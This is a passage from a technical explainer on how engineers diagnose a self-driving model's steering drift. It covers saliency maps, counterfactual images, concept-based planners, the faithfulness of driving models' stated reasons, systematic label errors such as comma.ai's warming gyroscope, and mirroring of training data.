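| Everything else | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | +0.0001 |
| Total | 0.0083 | 0.0073 | +0.0010 |

If we ignore whether each contribution is positive or negative, the lane markings and road edges make up 77% of the total influence and the sky only 6%. When we include the plus and minus signs, the sky accounts for 0.0007 of the 0.0010 by which the model steers too far left.

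An engineer who looked only at the map would probably miss the effect of a sky tint, because it is spread over so many pixels. If the markings and edges cover 3,000 pixels and the sky covers 52,000, the average marking pixel has about 230 times as much influence as the average sky pixel. On a map with 256 shades of grey in which the markings are white, the sky would be about one shade lighter than black. Adding up the contributions by region reveals the effect, if the engineers included the sky as a region.

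### PilotNet and causal attention

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) described a saliency method for PilotNet, Nvidia's steering network, that was fast enough to run in the test car. The method uses activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of gradients. Each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers produces a set of small maps whose high values mark where the layer responded strongly. The software averages the maps within each layer. It then enlarges the last layer's average to the size of the previous layer's and multiplies the two, so that only places active in both stay bright. It repeats this until it reaches the camera image, and scales the result from 0 to 1.

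The maps highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of other cars. On a street without markings they highlighted parked cars, and on another road they highlighted the grass at the edge, the same cue that had misled Pomerleau's network on the bridge. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, although the researchers believed the training data contained no such vehicle.

The researchers then tested whether the highlighted pixels controlled the steering. They selected the pixels above a threshold, added a margin of 30 pixels around them, and shifted this part of the image sideways while the rest stayed in place. They also shifted only the background, and then the whole image. They plotted the median change in steering over 200 images against the size of the shift. Shifting the highlighted parts changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting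 the background had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that PilotNet steered mainly by the highlighted objects. But the shift test can't rule out a response to the colour of the background, because a sky that moves 20 pixels sideways is still the same colour. A median can also hide a cue that matters in only a few images.

A more basic limitation in a drift investigation is that the method does not use PilotNet's last three layers, which turn the detected patterns into a steering command. If someone reversed the final output so that the car steered right instead of left, the map would be the same.

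Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the map into the network. Their model divides the image into a 10-by-20 grid and gives each cell an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies each cell's features by the cell's weight before computing the steering, so a cell with a weight of zero can't influence the current output. On recordings from comma.ai, the model steered about as accurately as a similar network without attention. Its average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54 degrees for the other network.

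A cell with a high weight doesn't necessarily affect the steering, because later layers may not use what it contains. For example, the model may give weight to trees where road signs often stand and then make no use of them. Kim and Canny therefore grouped the high-weight areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. They then removed the blobs that had no effect, which made up 62% of all blobs in the comma.ai recordings and 58% in a set from Hyundai.

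Engineers would have to change this filter to study drift. Blacking out a cue that causes drift should improve the steering, so a filter that keeps only cues whose removal worsens predictions might discard it. Recording the signed change in curvature avoids this problem.

### Checking whether a map depends on the model

Lane markings are among the sharpest edges in a road image, so an edge detector would highlight them too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some saliency methods produce maps that depend neither on the model nor on what it learned. They compared these methods to edge detection, which needs no model or training data.

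One of their checks replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers and makes the map again. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it can't learn anything useful about the images. In both cases the map should change markedly. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that only two of the tested methods fully passed. Many methods still produced a sensible-looking outline of a handwritten zero for a network that had learned from random labels and did no better than guessing.

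Engineers can run the first check on a driving model in minutes. They randomize the last layer, then the last two, and so on, and compare the maps at each step. The PilotNet method would fail at the first step because its map doesn't use the last three layers. Engineers should compare the maps numerically as well as by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* notes that for some methods, maps made before and after randomization looked very similar but differed on a numerical measure.

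Defenders of saliency maps replied that the results of these checks depended partly on the test images. If a picture contains only one object on a plain background, almost any method will highlight the object, whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that combine several objects or parts of objects, so that a trained network and a random one should produce visibly different maps. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation pass this version of the test.

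The reply weakens the case against particular methods, but engineers still need a check, because a road image has the same weakness as the plain pictures. The lane markings are both the most visible feature and the one a good model should use, so a map that highlights them is weak evidence about the model. Scenes where the most visible feature may not be the right one to use are more useful, such as a road with old markings that still show beside the new ones.

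### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A saliency map can depend on the model and still fail to reveal a shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a later study led by Adebayo, planted shortcuts in image datasets and tested three kinds of explanation on the resulting models: saliency maps, methods that measure a model's response to a chosen concept, and methods that list the most influential training images. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know which shortcut to look for, especially when the shortcut was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object. Saliency maps also gave false alarms, indicating a shortcut in models that didn't use one.

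Like the blurred background, a sky tint has no outline and lies behind everything else. A saliency map shows where an influence comes from but not which property of that place matters, so a person who sees a faint glow in the sky part of the map has no reason to attribute it to colour rather than to the horizon or clouds.

The study also included an experiment in which 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Engineers can borrow this design. Someone who already suspects that the network is responding to the sky will tend to see that in the map, so a colleague who doesn't know about the suspicion should look at maps from the drifting model and a healthy one without being told which is which.

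*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. It evaluates them by comparing explanations from models with a planted shortcut to explanations from models without one. Engineers could make a similar comparison using an older driving model that doesn't drift. On the same dusk images, the sky's contribution might be +0.0001 in the invented car's older model and +0.0007 in its current one. Engineers could notice that difference even if neither map looked odd on its own.

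Some newer methods search for the cue automatically. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from a trained image classifier and test images whose correct classes are known, and nobody has to name or label a suspected shortcut. The software cuts the images into patches, records the network's activations on them and breaks the activations down into a few recurring patterns called concepts. In one experiment, the classifier distinguished waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. One concept might respond to feathers and another to open water.

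The method finds the shortcut from the classifier's mistakes. When the classifier misses a waterbird, the software computes a small change to the activations that would help to correct the mistake, and notes which concepts the change switches on. When it wrongly reports a waterbird, the software notes which concepts the correction switches off. Each concept then receives the score

bias score = ½ (A + R)

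where A is the share of missed waterbirds for which the correction switches the concept on, and R is the share of false reports for which it switches the concept off. Both count changes in the opposite direction as negative. A waterbird photographed on land still has its feathers but lacks the water, so the correction tends to add water. This gives the background a high score and the feathers a low one.

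Concepts that scored above 0.55 reliably corresponded to backgrounds. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts, without retraining, improved accuracy on the worst-affected group of images by up to 17.9 percentage points. The method worked less well on photographs of faces, where the shortcut was gender and no concept matched it closely. A shortcut with no clear location in the image was again harder to isolate, though the background result suggests the method can find cues that are not objects.

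Steering has no classes, so engineers would have to adapt the method. They could treat moments when the model steers too far left as one kind of mistake and those when it steers too far right as another. Vitry and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is not yet known whether this works.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, use a different method that does require a suspected attribute. They train one network to predict that attribute and another to do the original task on data balanced for it. If the original model's map resembles the attribute network's map in ways that the balanced network's map doesn't explain, the model is probably using the shortcut. They group similar single-image maps, because an average over the whole dataset can hide a pattern that occurs in only some images. For the invented car, engineers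 should therefore make separate maps for the dusk drives.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation is a slightly altered version of an image for which the model gives a different answer. An algorithm searches for such a version, and the engineers look at what changed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that if the change does not affect the correct answer, the model may have learned a shortcut.

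To investigate a drift, engineers could use the algorithm to find the smallest change to an image that moves the steering 0.0007 to the right. If the result is the same road under a bluer sky, the sky's color may be contributing to the drift. A saliency map would not reveal this, because it shows where the network responded but not which property it responded to. The study recommends changing one concept at a time and generating several different images for each original, since a single image may reveal only one of several cues.

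*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) shows how such images can also measure how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. The researchers trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs on data in which the diagnosis was linked to the view of the X-ray. They varied the strength of this link in ten steps and tested each classifier on original images and on generated versions with the view changed. As the link grew stronger, performance declined gradually on the original images but fell towards chance on the generated ones.

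The search may find only tiny pixel changes that alter the output without changing anything a person would recognize, or the image generator may change the road along with the sky. Engineers should therefore treat the result as a hypothesis and test it by replaying real recordings.

### CW-Net on a real car

Engineers can also rebuild part of a network so that its decisions depend on quantities people can read. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues did this with Motional's experimental planner in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). *Nature* published a version in September 2026.

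The planner receives a description of the surrounding objects from perception software and generates several candidate paths. It encodes each path, together with the scene, as a list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a score. The new version, called CW-Net, replaces the final layer with two parts:

score = R′(C(E(scene, path)))

Here E is the original encoding. C is a classifier that assigns probabilities to named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and R′ computes the score from those probabilities alone. The researchers trained C on labelled situations, trained R′ to prefer the same paths as the original planner, and left the rest unchanged. In simulation, the driving results differed from the original's by less than 1%.

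On a closed course, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the reason. But the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" rose shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead, which gave the researchers a reason to doubt the driver's assumption. When they removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place with a similar rise in probability, confirming that the cone was not the cause. It remained unknown why the planner responded as if a stopped vehicle were there.

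In tests with a cyclist, the car always stopped safely, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed the low probability and began to engage the system at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the planner lacked suitable input about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, but the car's rule-based safety software had overridden it each time. The car's safe stops therefore hid the planner's fault. Safety software that nudges a car back towards the lane centre could hide a drifting planner in the same way.

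The researchers also showed the events to 120 people online. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first impression (average rating 3.37) than those who saw a generic explanation (5.46).

The explanations are causal in the sense that the score depends only on the concept probabilities, but the concept names describe those probabilities imperfectly. On test data, when the classifier reported a concept, it was right only 23% of the time. CW-Net also only imitates the original planner, which may have made the same choices for other reasons.

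The greater obstacle to diagnosing a steering drift is that CW-Net can explain a decision only with concepts that someone has defined and labelled. In these tests, the concepts were types of traffic situation. Engineers could add a concept such as "low sun", but they would first have to suspect that the light was affecting the steering.

### A driving model's stated reasons

Some recent driving models output a short explanation along with their planned path, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on an earlier version of Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, describes a model whose explanation is meant to link what is visible in the scene to a driving decision, which then shapes the path.

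Such text can sound right without being the reason the model chose its path. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets two conditions for a stated reason to count as an explanation. The decision must depend on the reasoning, so that changing an important step changes the result, and the reasoning must disclose all the critical causes. A model that drifts left because of a dusk sky but writes "keep lane" fails the second condition, even if those words influence its path.

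Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the first condition in *VLADriveBench*. They let a model process a scene in the CARLA simulator, swapped its written reasoning for other text and compared the resulting paths. As a control, they put the model's own text back in the same way, and the path did not change at all.

When Alpamayo 1.5 was driving on an empty road, inserted text about a car ahead shortened the distance it planned to travel over the next two seconds by 0.39 metres on average, and text telling it to accelerate lengthened that distance by 0.08 metres. The text could also override what the cameras showed. When it said that the road was clear, the simulated car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it had always stopped without that text. Even with the text inserted, it still stopped for a car blocking the lane.

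ORION, another model, also responded to its text, but not to the meaning. Text that had once accompanied braking shortened the distance it planned to travel in three seconds by 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by almost as much (0.43 metres), and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. Yet ORION's stated intentions generally matched its actions more closely than Alpamayo's did near obstacles. Agreement between words and driving is therefore poor evidence that the words guide the driving, since both may depend separately on the same images.

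Nguyen and colleagues warn that the effects they measured in Alpamayo are probably upper limits. The model learned from real roads, so unfamiliar simulated images may have made it rely more on the text. They measured changes in speed and distance, not in steering.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether the earlier Alpamayo R1's explanation changes when its path does. Both work at Nvidia, which makes the model. They added noise or fog to real recordings, or changed their brightness, and compared the model's output before and after in 1,996 scenes. The path changed by an average of 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when the explanation changed.

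The paper defines each of these figures as the square root of the sum of the squared deviations at all 64 points of the path. Dividing by √64, or 8, gives a typical deviation per point of about 0.5 metres when the explanation is unchanged and 2.7 metres when it changes. The deviation can be forwards as well as sideways.

On the same scale, a path shifted 20 centimetres to the left along its whole length would score 1.6 metres (0.2 × 8). The median score was 2.2 metres among cases in which the explanation stayed exactly the same, so a drift as large as the invented car's could easily occur without any change in the explanation.

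Explanations can also change with little effect on the accuracy of the planned path. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj dimmed the images to 40% of their original brightness, 39% of the explanations changed, but the average distance between the planned and recorded paths rose only from 2.00 to 2.06 metres. They call the link between explanation and path correlational, since both may depend on the same features inside the network. They also found that the model's statements that the lane ahead was clear were just as confident with degraded images as with sharp ones.

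*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (2026) gives a less favourable assessment. Its abstract reports that in 300 outputs of Alpamayo R1 across 100 scenes, the written reasoning matched the scene only 42.5% of the time, and the average consistency between reasoning and action was 48.3%.

If a drifting model writes out its reasons, engineers can adapt the text swap to test whether that text causes the drift. They replace the text with the same neutral sentence on every dusk and midday recording and measure the signed curvature error again. If the dusk error remains, something other than the text is causing it. If the error disappears, they can restore the original sentences one at a time to find which ones move the path to the left.

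## Checking the training labels

Replay and saliency maps can show what a driving model responds to, but not whether its training labels were correct. Software usually computes these path labels from the car's sensor data, and a fault in that software can shift every label to the same side.

### How software computes a path label

The path label for a video frame is the path the car drove over the next few seconds, as seen from the car at that moment. To find it, developers run the recording through a localizer, software that reconstructs the car's motion from its sensor data. *A Commute in Data* (Schäfer, Santana and colleagues, 2018) describes the localizer that comma.ai used for a public dataset of 33 hours of highway driving in California. A gyroscope measured the turning rate 100 times a second, a camera took 20 frames a second, and a satellite receiver logged raw signals 10 times a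 second.

Each sensor makes up for a weakness of the others. Adding up the gyroscope readings gives a smooth record of the car's heading, but any constant error in the readings adds up too. Satellite positions don't accumulate errors, but each one can be off by about a metre. An algorithm called ORB picks out small high-contrast details in a video frame and finds them again in the next, and their movement across the image shows how the camera moved. A Kalman filter combines these measurements into a position and direction for every frame.

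The software labels each frame by taking the car's positions over the following seconds and converting them to distances ahead of and beside the car. Bojarski and colleagues describe the same conversion for Nvidia's PilotNet. A label can also be a single number, such as the curvature of the car's path. Hajnorouzali, Wang and colleagues trained a network on this curvature in *Curvature-Based End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning at Intersections* (2026), and computed it by dividing the car's turning rate by its speed.

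The inputs have changed little. The localizer data in *comma 1M*, a newer public dataset from comma.ai, combines satellite signals, gyroscope and accelerometer readings, camera features and constraints on how a car can move. comma.ai's in-car software no longer uses satellite positions for localization, because erratic readings occasionally made the estimate worse. Software that computes labels after the drive has the whole recording, so it can compare a doubtful reading with those before and after it.

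Other programs may process the recorded path before it becomes a label. Before *openpilot 0.10*, an optimization program in comma.ai's training system calculated a feasible way to follow the human path, and the driving model learned from the result. In 0.10, a large network that simulates driving replaced that program. Engineers therefore begin an audit by listing every program that creates or changes the labels.

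### Why a shared error survives training

Suppose that a gyroscope reads 0.05 degrees per second too far to the right. In radians, that is 0.00087 per second. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the error in curvature is

0.00087 / 25 = 0.000035 per metre

On a straight road, the label then bends slightly to the right. By the formula for a car with a small steering bias, its far end after 100 metres is off by

0.000035 × 100² / 2 ≈ 0.17 metres

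If some drives have label errors to the right and others have equally large errors to the left, the model learns almost none of the error. The image doesn't show which way a particular label is wrong, so the model's best prediction is the average. If the gyroscope errors in 10,000 drives scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees per second, their average is typically about 0.0005 degrees per second, a hundredth of that. But if every drive has the same error of 0.05 degrees per second to the right, the average is off by the same amount, and adding more drives doesn't reduce it.

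Whether the errors are mostly to one side can therefore matter more than their size. Schäfer and colleagues estimated that the car's heading in their dataset was typically off by at most 0.25 degrees. An error of 0.25 degrees shifts the end of a 100-metre path sideways by 0.44 metres, more than twice the gyroscope error in the example. If these errors are as often to the left as to the right, they do little harm.

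*Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reproduces an experiment in which researchers trained an object-detection network on labels with increasingly large errors added. Random errors harmed the network's performance much less than shifting all the labels the same way. The experiment measured detection rather than steering, but random errors average out the same way in both.

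However, label errors cancel only among scenes that the network can't distinguish. If leftward errors at night balance rightward errors by day, the average error over all the data is zero, but the network can detect whether it is dark and learn both errors.

### The gyroscope that warmed up

In 2017, comma.ai's driving model kept slightly to the right. Messages between employees show that they knew about this for months but had no satisfactory explanation. The company later said that it had few users and poor logs, and that it ran no closed-loop tests in simulation. The only training score it tracked was a unitless error on held-out recordings.

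comma.ai found the main cause by the end of that year. It had trained its models to predict the car's future path and the lane lines, using labels from a localizer that relied partly on a gyroscope. Gyroscopes usually register a small rotation even when still. The company's devices ran Android phone software, which measured this error whenever the device was at rest and subtracted it from later readings.

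The correction for the gyroscope's error was right at the start of a drive, while the car was parked. As the device heated up, the error changed and the correction no longer fitted. According to comma.ai, the phone software never updated the correction because the device never came to rest again during the drive. (The company doesn't explain why stops at traffic lights didn't help. Perhaps an idling engine shook the device too much.) The error changed with temperature in a similar way on every device, so all the recordings were biased toward the same side, and the model learned that bias.

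Correcting a gyroscope at standstill is common practice. In *IMU gyro values dont' seem right*, a thread on the forum of the lidar maker Ouster, a respondent recommends averaging 10 to 100 readings at the start of each session and subtracting the average. In another thread, *IMU temperature calibration*, a user reports that the gyroscope's offset changes as the device heats up. A respondent warns that temperature isn't the only cause, so a one-time temperature calibration won't solve the problem, and recommends combining the gyroscope with another sensor.

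comma.ai did not publish the size of the error, but a gyroscope in its devices gives an idea of it. The recordings that Schäfer and colleagues released a year later came from devices with an LSM6DS3 chip. For this chip, the *LSM6DS3 datasheet* lists a typical change of 0.05 degrees per second for each degree Celsius, so one degree of warming is enough to produce the error in the example above. With the correction strength assumed earlier, 0.005, that error would move the car less than a centimetre. Warming by 20 degrees would produce an error of one degree per second and, if the localizer corrected none of it, an offset of 14 centimetres. A drift of that size is noticeable, though the 20 degrees are only a guess.

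Better temperature correction helps, but some error can remain. Analog Devices' *Calibrating iMEMS® Gyroscopes* describes a three-temperature calibration for another family of gyroscopes that limits the error to 250 degrees per hour. That is 0.07 degrees per second, still more than in the example. Android's *Sensor types* describes a chip with an error of up to one degree per second, which calibration might reduce to below 0.01 degrees per second. At 25 m/s, the end of a 100-metre label would then be off by at most 3.5 centimetres.

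comma.ai fixed the drift with a more comprehensive localizer that accounted for the gyroscope's error accurately. A localizer can do this by treating the error as one more unknown and working it out from the other sensors. Over 100 metres, a sideways error of 0.17 metres disappears in the noise of the satellite positions. But it grows with the square of the distance, so after a minute at 25 m/s the gyroscope's version of a straight road would be about 39 metres off to the side. Satellite positions accurate to a metre or two easily show that the car didn't go there. Android also offers an uncalibrated gyroscope reading that reports the phone's estimated correction separately, so a localizer can replace it with its own.

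A fault like this is hard for a driver to recognize. The gyroscope warmed up during the recordings used to train the model, so the car pulls to the right from the first minute of a cold start, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that heat was the cause.

### Why held-out recordings don't reveal the error

comma.ai did test its models on recordings it had left out of training. But the same localizer had produced the labels for those recordings. If b is the error that all labels share, then

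label = true path + b

A model that has learned these labels perfectly also outputs the true path plus b. Its measured error on the held-out recordings is zero, even though its real error is b. A model that planned the true path would score worse, so a team choosing by score would pick the one that drifts. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) says more generally that poor labels can lead developers to overestimate or underestimate a network and to select the wrong model.

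Recordings from other cars don't help if their devices share the error. Even correct labels might not reveal it if the team looks only at the average absolute error. In the tests by Hajnorouzali and colleagues, the average absolute error in curvature was 0.028, about 800 times the gyroscope error in the example. They made all their recordings with one device in one car, so a constant error in its measured turning rate would have affected both the training and the validation labels.

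A closed-loop test can reveal the drift if engineers measure the car's position from the lane lines on the road. If they measure it from the labelled path, part of the error cancels again.

### A reflection on the bonnet

In 2019, comma.ai began receiving complaints about cars leaving their lane on clearly marked roads. The driving model was detecting a lane line down the middle of the lane. After collecting more examples, the engineers saw that all of them came from bright daylight.

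The engineers found the same false line in the training labels. In certain light, the sun made a bright white patch on the bonnet, and the labelling software mistook it for a piece of lane marking. The patch always appeared just in front of the car, so when the software joined these pieces along the car's path, it drew a continuous line through the middle of the lane.

The false line moved the car because openpilot still steered mainly by lane lines. According to comma.ai's *Autonomy*, the software used the model's predicted path only where the lines were unclear, and steering by that path didn't become the default until July 2022. If the software mistook the false line for the left edge of a 3.6-metre lane, it would steer the car toward the middle of the right half, 0.9 metres too far to the right.

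To fix this, comma.ai added correct labels for these scenes and retrained the detector that finds lane lines for the labels. It then trained a new driving model on the improved labels. Retraining only the driving model on the old labels would have taught it the same false line again.

### Headlights on a long bend

In October 2020, several users complained that openpilot crossed the inner lane line in bends. All the examples came from long, sweeping bends at night, and the model's predicted path and lane lines were both too far towards the inside.

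The localizer had computed the car's motion incorrectly in these bends. It assumes that the details it tracks in the video are fixed to the road. But where headlights shone on a long continuous line, such as the double yellow line in mid-road, the ORB algorithm picked out edges created by the light, which moved with the car. When the scene contained few other details, the localizer relied on these false ones and consistently erred towards the inside of the bend. Schäfer and colleagues had noted in 2018 that highway video offered fewer good features to track than other datasets.

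comma.ai improved how the localizer matched these details and rejected those that didn't fit the rest. A model retrained on the new labels resolved the complaints.

With equal numbers of left and right bends, these errors cancel in a signed average, and they cancel in the mirror test too. Engineers can instead count errors towards the inside of the bend as positive, whether the road bends left or right.

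The training simulator, as well as the labels, can cause a car to cut bends. comma.ai later traced a similar habit to its simulator's simplified physics, which caused a constant bias in bends. Improving the simulated physics and the path planner reduced the average bias by about 40%. Comparing day and night driving helps distinguish this fault from the headlight fault, since the simulator's physics doesn't depend on light.

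### Comparing labels with an independent measurement

To audit the labels, engineers need a measurement that doesn't share the suspected fault. They can get one from a car with a survey-grade positioning system or from a road with surveyed lane lines. A second localizer isn't independent if it uses the same gyroscope.

The reference used to check the labels has errors of its own, which engineers should measure first. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compares the vehicle paths in a public dataset from the driverless-taxi company Waymo with a separate set of paths extracted from aerial video. To test the accuracy of the aerial paths, the researchers marked 40 points by hand along a 2.2-kilometre stretch of road and compared distances. The marks were accurate to about 0.3 metres. That is too coarse to check a single label whose end is 0.17 metres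 off, but if the errors are random, averaging 400 comparisons reduces them to 1.5 centimetres.

Some checks need no extra equipment:

- After a drive, engineers can leave the warm device running in the parked car and read the uncalibrated gyroscope. The true turning rate is zero, so whatever it reports is its error.
- They can drive a loop and stop where they started, facing the same way. The turning rates should add up to exactly one full turn. After ten minutes, an error of 0.05 degrees per second would put the total 30 degrees out.
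- They can label the same road in both directions. As in the two-way comparison of offsets, half the sum of the two signed curvatures is the error.

Repeated drives in one direction are less useful. Schäfer and colleagues estimated the accuracy of their satellite positions from how much the measured road height varied between passes over the same five-metre square. This works well for random errors, but it misses an error that is the same on every pass, because the passes still agree.

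### Plotting the signed error

With a reference in hand, engineers calculate the signed error of each label and plot it against the conditions of the recording. comma.ai's faults would have shown up in different plots:

| Fault | Error averaged over all recordings | Plot that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm gyroscope | To the right | Device temperature, or time since the start |
| Bonnet reflection | Possibly near zero | Brightness and direction of sunlight |
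| Headlights | Near zero if left and right bends balance | Error towards the inside of the bend, by day and by night |

Temperature usually rises with time since the start, but engineers can separate the two by using recordings that begin with a warm device. They should also plot the errors by device. If most devices have errors scattered around zero and one has errors far to one side, its recordings do little harm unless they make up a large share of the data. If the errors from all the devices fall on the same side of zero, the model will learn the error.

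The way the sideways error grows with distance along the labelled path also helps identify its cause. A gyroscope error bends the path, so the sideways error roughly quadruples when the distance doubles, from 4 centimetres at 50 metres to 17 at 100. An error in the assumed camera angle rotates the whole path, so the sideways error only doubles over the same distance.

### Reading the worst examples by eye

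Plots only help with conditions that someone thought to record. comma.ai's engineers found the reflection and the headlight fault by looking at failures and checking what the scenes had in common. To do this systematically, engineers can sort the labels by error and review the worst few hundred with the labelled path and lane lines drawn over the video.

When engineers don't have a reference for every recording, they can sort the recordings by how much the label differs from the model's output. Bojarski and colleagues ran a trained PilotNet over newly labelled data and sent the examples with the largest differences to their most experienced labellers. This finds isolated mistakes but misses a lean shared by all the labels, because a model trained on labels that lean to the right will produce output that leans to the right and matches the new labels.

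Automatic checks can also miss small errors. *trajdata* (2023), which puts many datasets of recorded movement into one format, reports how often the recorded vehicles collide, accelerate implausibly or leave the road, and recommends such checks for automatically produced labels. A label that bends by 17 centimetres over 100 metres would normally pass all of them. A person inspecting the label would also miss the bend, because 17 centimetres at that distance is only about a tenth of a degree, or one or two pixels in many camera images.

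Even careful and expensive labelling can leave errors. Stanford DAWN's *Finding Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports that in a public driving dataset from a leading labelling company, more than 70% of the validation scenes were missing at least one box around an object. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in widely used datasets. The errors occur because a lidar scans different parts of the scene at slightly different times, and a vehicle at 25 m/s moves 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second. Correcting them changed benchmark results by more than the usual difference between a new method and its predecessor. These labels describe other vehicles rather than the car's own path, but they show that large, systematic errors can go unnoticed in data that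 many teams use.

For the invented car, engineers draw 100 dusk recordings and 100 midday recordings from the training data, all on roads with surveyed lane lines. At 50 metres ahead, the labels are on average 1 centimetre too far left at dusk and 2 centimetres too far left at midday. The errors have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres across recordings, so each average has a standard error of 2 centimetres. Label errors this small can't explain why the car drifts 20 centimetres further left at dusk than at other times. The model may instead have learned to associate a dusk sky with steering left because the two happened to coincide in correctly labelled recordings.

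## Checking what the training data associates with turning

A driving model can learn to pull to one side even when its training labels are correct. It also learns how often the recorded cars turned each way and what else was in view when they turned, and either can bias its steering.

### Circuits driven in one direction

The simplest case is a test track. On a closed circuit that doesn't cross itself, a car turns through one full circle per lap, whatever bends lie along the way. If the lap is 1,000 metres long and the car drives anticlockwise, its average curvature is

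2π / 1000 ≈ 0.0063 per metre

to the left. When an image doesn't show where the road goes, a network that minimizes squared error falls back on an average of the labels. Even if this average makes up only a tenth of the output, it adds about 0.0006 per metre to the left, as much as the 0.1-degree steering bias used earlier.

Samak, Samak and Kandhasamy (2020) encountered this problem in *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning*, while using a modified version of Udacity's driving simulator. Their recordings contained more steering to one side than the other because the car had gone round the track in one direction. For the simplest track, they drove five laps each way and also mirrored some of the images.

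The driver of RollE, a small real vehicle, favoured the left on the remote control while recording training data. *Affordable Modular Autonomous Vehicle Development Platform* (2020) reports that the trained model learned this bias, even though mirroring had made the data more balanced.

In *Experiments in Autonomous Driving Through Imitation Learning* (2020), the car pulled to the left, so the driver kept correcting to the right, and these corrections became training labels. Most labels were for driving straight, and most of the rest were for steering right. The network gave almost the same command for every image, nearly straight but slightly to the right, and the car drove in circles.

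### Mirroring and resampling

Developers usually correct this by adding a mirrored copy of each training image, labeled with the opposite curvature, so every left bend has a matching right bend. They can instead flip each image with a probability of one half. Flipping fewer images leaves part of the imbalance. If 80% of the bends go left and developers flip a quarter of the images, 65% still go left, which may be why RollE's model kept its steering bias.

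*Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles through Input Selection* (2026) measured the benefit of mirrored training data for a related task, in which a network estimated a car's sideways speed from its sensor readings. Creating mirrored data by reversing the sign of the sideways signals reduced the error by 11% and 9% on two cars that the network had not learned from. However, sensor readings are easy to mirror because they contain no road signs or oncoming traffic.

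Flipping camera images can misrepresent signs and lanes. In *CURE-TSR* (2017), adding flipped images lowered the accuracy of traffic-sign recognition by more than 6.5%, mainly because many signs aren't symmetrical. Samak and colleagues did not flip their recordings from a mountain road, because that would have put the car in the other lane.

*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) describes using mirrored American recordings to train a steering model for countries that drive on the left. The model's predictions jumped between −60 and +80 degrees, a wider range than the −50 to +40 degrees of a model trained on the unmirrored recordings. The paper attributes this to mirrored signs and reversed lane layouts. Training on mirrored images first and then on real recordings from left-hand traffic gave the best results.

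Mirroring can also remove a correction that the car needs. If a car pulls left and its labels are steering commands, those labels include the driver's constant correction to the right. Mirroring adds an equal number of corrections to the left, so the two cancel and the car drifts left again. Mirroring also preserves any cue that changes sides with the bend. If the sun was on the left in most left bends, it is on the right in the mirrored copies, and a model can still learn to steer towards it.

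Evidence on the overall benefit is mixed. In *Behavioral Cloning Models Reality Check for Autonomous Driving* (2024), researchers tried mirroring and other image changes but dropped them, partly because earlier studies had found little benefit. Their own comparison gives little support for that decision, because they took the much lower training error without the changes as a sign that the model was memorizing its data.

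Resampling addresses a different imbalance, the large share of straight driving. In the recordings behind *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018), more than 90% of the steering-wheel angles were within 10 degrees of straight, or about half a degree at the road wheels. The researchers tried discarding about 50% and then 85% of the straight examples, and repeating the sharp turns. *Incorporating Orientations into End-to-end Driving Model for Steering Control* (2021) describes two other approaches. One divides the steering angles into 199 ranges and keeps at most 2,000 images from each, and the other gives errors in sharp turns more weight during training.

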